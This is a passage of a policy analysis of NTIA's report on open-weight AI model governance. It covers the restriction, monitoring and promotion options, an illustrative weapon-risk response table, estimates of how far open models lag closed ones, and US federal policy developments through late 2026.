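NTIA first considered restricting weights. The government could ban the wide distribution of certain models, control their export, license the firms that get them, or make developers release them in stages. Restrictions might keep dangerous tools, such as models trained on biological data, away from people who would misuse them, and make it harder for rival countries to build on American work. But they would slow safety research that depends on access to weights, and could drive investment and talent abroad. They might also fail to prevent the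 harms they are meant to prevent, because people make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent, with models far too small to count as dual-use foundation models, and foreign developers could keep publishing weights regardless of US policy. Some commenters added that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

Another option was to monitor both open and closed models continuously and build the capacity to respond. This would give the government time to hire experts and let it target specific risks. It would also be expensive for the government and for the companies required to supply information, and compulsory disclosure could expose trade secrets. NTIA conceded that a badly run program could cost the public a lot of money without substantially reducing the risks.

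Finally, the government could accept openness, or promote it through subsidies and purchasing rules. A hands-off policy would burden developers least, and active support could help small businesses and academic researchers. But NTIA thought that this option would make new risks harder for the government to understand, and that promoting openness might well make some of them worse.

NTIA chose monitoring, with some support for open models. It found too little evidence of marginal risk to conclude either that restrictions were "currently appropriate" or "that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". It also argued that a ban would cut off evidence, because researchers and regulators learn about open models partly by using them. That argument is good when the likely harms are modest and visible, but much weaker when the first clear evidence might be an attack that kills many people.

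### The recommended steps

The first step is to collect evidence. NTIA wanted the government to encourage and standardize audits and, "if appropriate", compel them. It was particularly interested in closed models that outperform the best open ones, because they are a good indication of what open models will be able to do later. It also wanted criteria for which models developers should test before releasing the weights, with the results made public as far as possible. The government would fund research and keep a portfolio of specific risks, including unlikely ones, each with its own indicators, thresholds and possible responses.

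Officials would then compare the indicators with the thresholds. NTIA listed ten factors for deciding which models to watch, including training data, versatility and measured performance, because any single number, such as a parameter count, goes out of date. The work would require lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers. NTIA said the government "does not currently have the capacity" to monitor many of these risks and respond effectively, so its recommendation depended on expertise the government did not yet have.

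The last step is to act if the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit. A model that did slightly more harm than good would therefore stay available. NTIA explained that restrictions should require significant evidence because they would impose heavy burdens. The government could ban a model completely, allow the public to use it only through a hosted service, or require sites that share models to exclude it. In many cases, though, NTIA expected the best measures not to involve model weights. Better email filters, for example, could reduce the harm from phishing.

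### One cell of the monitoring template

NTIA's appendix illustrates the process with the risk that a model helps someone in the United States make a weapon. It uses two indicators: how much education a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, and how easily that person can get the materials. Each combination has a set of possible responses:

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctoral degree |
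|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Response 0 is to do nothing, response 1 is to restrict open weights and access to closed models for specific classes of models, and response 2 is to restrict materials. Response 3 is to put security controls on fine-tuning closed models with certain data, such as biological data. The degrees are in a relevant specialty.

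Suppose testers find that a model can guide someone with a specialized master's degree through making a weapon, using materials that a specialty supplier sells without legal restrictions. The table gives "1 or 2", so the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If it heavily regulated the materials, the case would move to the bottom row, where the answer is 0, and developers could keep publishing weights. But if a later model enabled a hobbyist to make the same weapon, the answer would become 1 even with that regulation.

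NTIA meant the table only as an illustration, and a working version would need more information. It does not show whether the person could have made the weapon without the model, although NTIA told evaluators to consider how much additional help the model gives. The table also does not distinguish a capability that exists only in closed models from one found in models anyone can already download, and the third condition for marginal risk depends on that distinction.

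### Where CTA and NTIA differ

The two known passages of CTA's comment leave gaps, so this comparison also uses its filings to other agencies in early 2024.

| Issue | CTA | NTIA |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions now | Opposed, by inference; neither passage states this | The evidence does not justify them |
| Restrictions later | Undocumented | Keep the option |
| Marginal risk | Should be the focus; choice of baseline undocumented | The basis for action, with three conditions |
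| Benefits of openness | Wider scrutiny, more research, better and safer products | Similar, plus competition and confidentiality |
| Voluntary practice | Undocumented in the comment; favored in its filing to NIST | Encourage standards and audits |
| Compulsory audits and disclosure | Undocumented in the comment; its filing to NIST criticized inflexible, costly audits | Compel them "if appropriate", including for some closed models |

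The main difference seems to be whether audits and disclosure are compulsory. Later restrictions are not a clear second difference, because there is no evidence that CTA wanted to rule them out.

CTA and NTIA disagree less than they appear to about what companies should be required to do. NTIA would require audits only where the government has the authority, and its worries about cost and proprietary information resemble the objections CTA had raised with NIST. CTA wanted a national law requiring companies to adopt a governance framework. They disagree more clearly about whether outsiders should see the results, since CTA had proposed that companies assess themselves and keep their answers private.

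Developers hold much of the evidence that a marginal-risk test needs. If the government waits for someone to demonstrate a risk before restricting weights, and developers decide which tests to run and publish, then the companies that would be restricted control much of the evidence for restricting them. This is probably the best argument for NTIA's position. A defender of voluntary practice could reply that some developers already publish such tests, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and that legal requirements would encourage others to do the minimum. But a voluntary system provides the least information about developers who are reluctant to publish their results.

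Compelling audits is also less important for open models than for closed ones. Once weights are public, the government can download and test them without anyone's permission. It needs the developer's cooperation or a legal power to examine a closed model in depth, or to test an open model before release. A rule compelling audits would therefore matter most to companies that keep their weights private, even though the consultation was about open weights.

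### How long the policymaking runway is

One reason to examine closed models is to estimate how long open-weight models will take to match a capability after leading closed models achieve it. NTIA called this period the "policymaking runway", and restrictions work best then.

Commenters in 2024 disagreed about how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated a year and a half, while Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year based on human ratings. Stability AI counted about eight months before Llama 2 70B rivaled OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and ten before another open model, Falcon-180B, surpassed it. Meta told NTIA that no general estimate was possible.

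The most recent overall estimate is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general performance to find when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4. It grew even though neither score changed, because this method adds a day to the gap every day until a better open model appears.

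The gap is longer in cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a study of October 16, 2026 found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models.

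| Estimate | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | About 18 months | Benchmark scores |
| Unlearn.AI, 2024 | 6 to 12 months | Human ratings |
| Stability AI, 2024 | 8 to 10 months | Two open models and GPT-3.5 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months on average since January | General capability index |
| AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Cybersecurity tests |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Cybersecurity index |
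| Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days | General performance index |

The runway has probably shortened since early 2024, but these methods are too different to show by how much. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of eight to ten months on those with private data, but four to six months on public ones. Developers may be tuning open models to the public benchmarks, or the questions may have leaked into the training data. Either would make the gap on public benchmarks look shorter than it is.

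Models with similar overall scores can differ greatly in one dangerous skill. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 was just 95 days behind at its release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presented joint tests by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in this assessment, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). A government that watched only the general index would have overestimated how close Kimi K3 was to the best hacking models.

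That reassurance did not last long. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party described a newer model from Zhipu, the company behind GLM. In September, an American developer had found the model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattack tools. Mythos Preview, an American model, had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees concluded that a six-month American lead in cybersecurity could no longer be assumed. Epoch AI's estimate of the lead is slightly longer, but it comes from an index that averages many tasks, and a government may have to respond as soon as a model can do one dangerous task.

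Even six months is a short time to make policy. The consultation and report alone had a 270-day deadline, almost three times the 93-day gap. The government could gain some time by examining closed models before their release because, as Raschka noted, laboratories may reach a given score privately well before the public sees it. This is a practical argument for the access to closed models that NTIA wanted.

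More lead time would not solve the problem of foreign releases. The leading American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, which put it about three months behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the United States had blocked Ergo, people who wanted a capable model could have downloaded Kimi instead. By NTIA's test, Ergo's release probably added little risk, unless it is unusually good at some dangerous task.

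### Federal policy after the report

NTIA had already delivered its advice when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. But the revocation removed the order's instruction that the Department of Commerce collect reports from developers of the most powerful models, which was the closest existing policy to compulsory disclosure.

The White House's July 2025 *America's AI Action Plan* moved toward promoting openness. It left the decision to release weights with developers, called for a supportive environment for open models, and asked NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt them. It also kept some monitoring by having CAISI evaluate advanced models for national security risks. CAISI's work on Kimi K3 resembles the evidence-gathering that NTIA recommended, but the United States cannot withdraw a Chinese company's weights if the results are alarming, so such tests are more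 useful for warning American users and preparing defenses.

In June 2026 the administration became more cautious about the most advanced models. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that a new order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess such models before release. *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) describes the order's framework as voluntary.

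Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that American open-weight models were exempt. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relied on American press reports, the framework covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities. Open-weight models might need review later if their capabilities jumped.

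The exemption is reasonable in that closed models usually acquire dangerous capabilities first, so testing them gives the government some notice of what open models will do. But NTIA had also wanted criteria for testing open models before release, the last point at which a test can prevent harm. The exemption also means the government would have to detect a jump in open models' capabilities some other way, possibly after the weights are released.

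The framework may also not be entirely voluntary. Xinhua reported that some people in the industry thought it risky to release a model without the review, and an October article by Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions* refers in its title to a "de facto" licensing system. The White House had still not published the framework, and Conner found it unclear which models the framework covered. Companies therefore faced pressure to comply with rules that the public could not read, whereas NTIA had wanted as much openness about testing as possible.

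The administration continued to prefer cooperation to regulation. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised this approach when the White House announced the order and the accord on September 29. However, the administration's support for open weights had limits. Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that open weights were missing from an August list of 15 technologies critical to national security.

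By then much of the debate was about Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of Axios reporting, described officials considering purchasing restrictions and security warnings instead of an outright ban. It also reported that the Department of Commerce had examined adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, and claimed that this would effectively block American access to their technology. That seems wrong for open weights, because the list mainly restricts exports to the named companies, and Zhipu was already listed when it published the model that worried Congress.

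Remler (2026) argued in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that neither a ban nor inaction would serve American interests. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's output. Zhou expected a mix of technical defenses, purchasing bans and support for American alternatives.

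The congressional report of November 20 took a similar position. Its first recommendations were to build an American alternative and find out which models American organizations were running. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner found that companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American ones, and that much of this use was hard to track. They also found that no American open-weight model could compete at the price and performance customers wanted. Amazon released Ergo's weights 11 days after the report.
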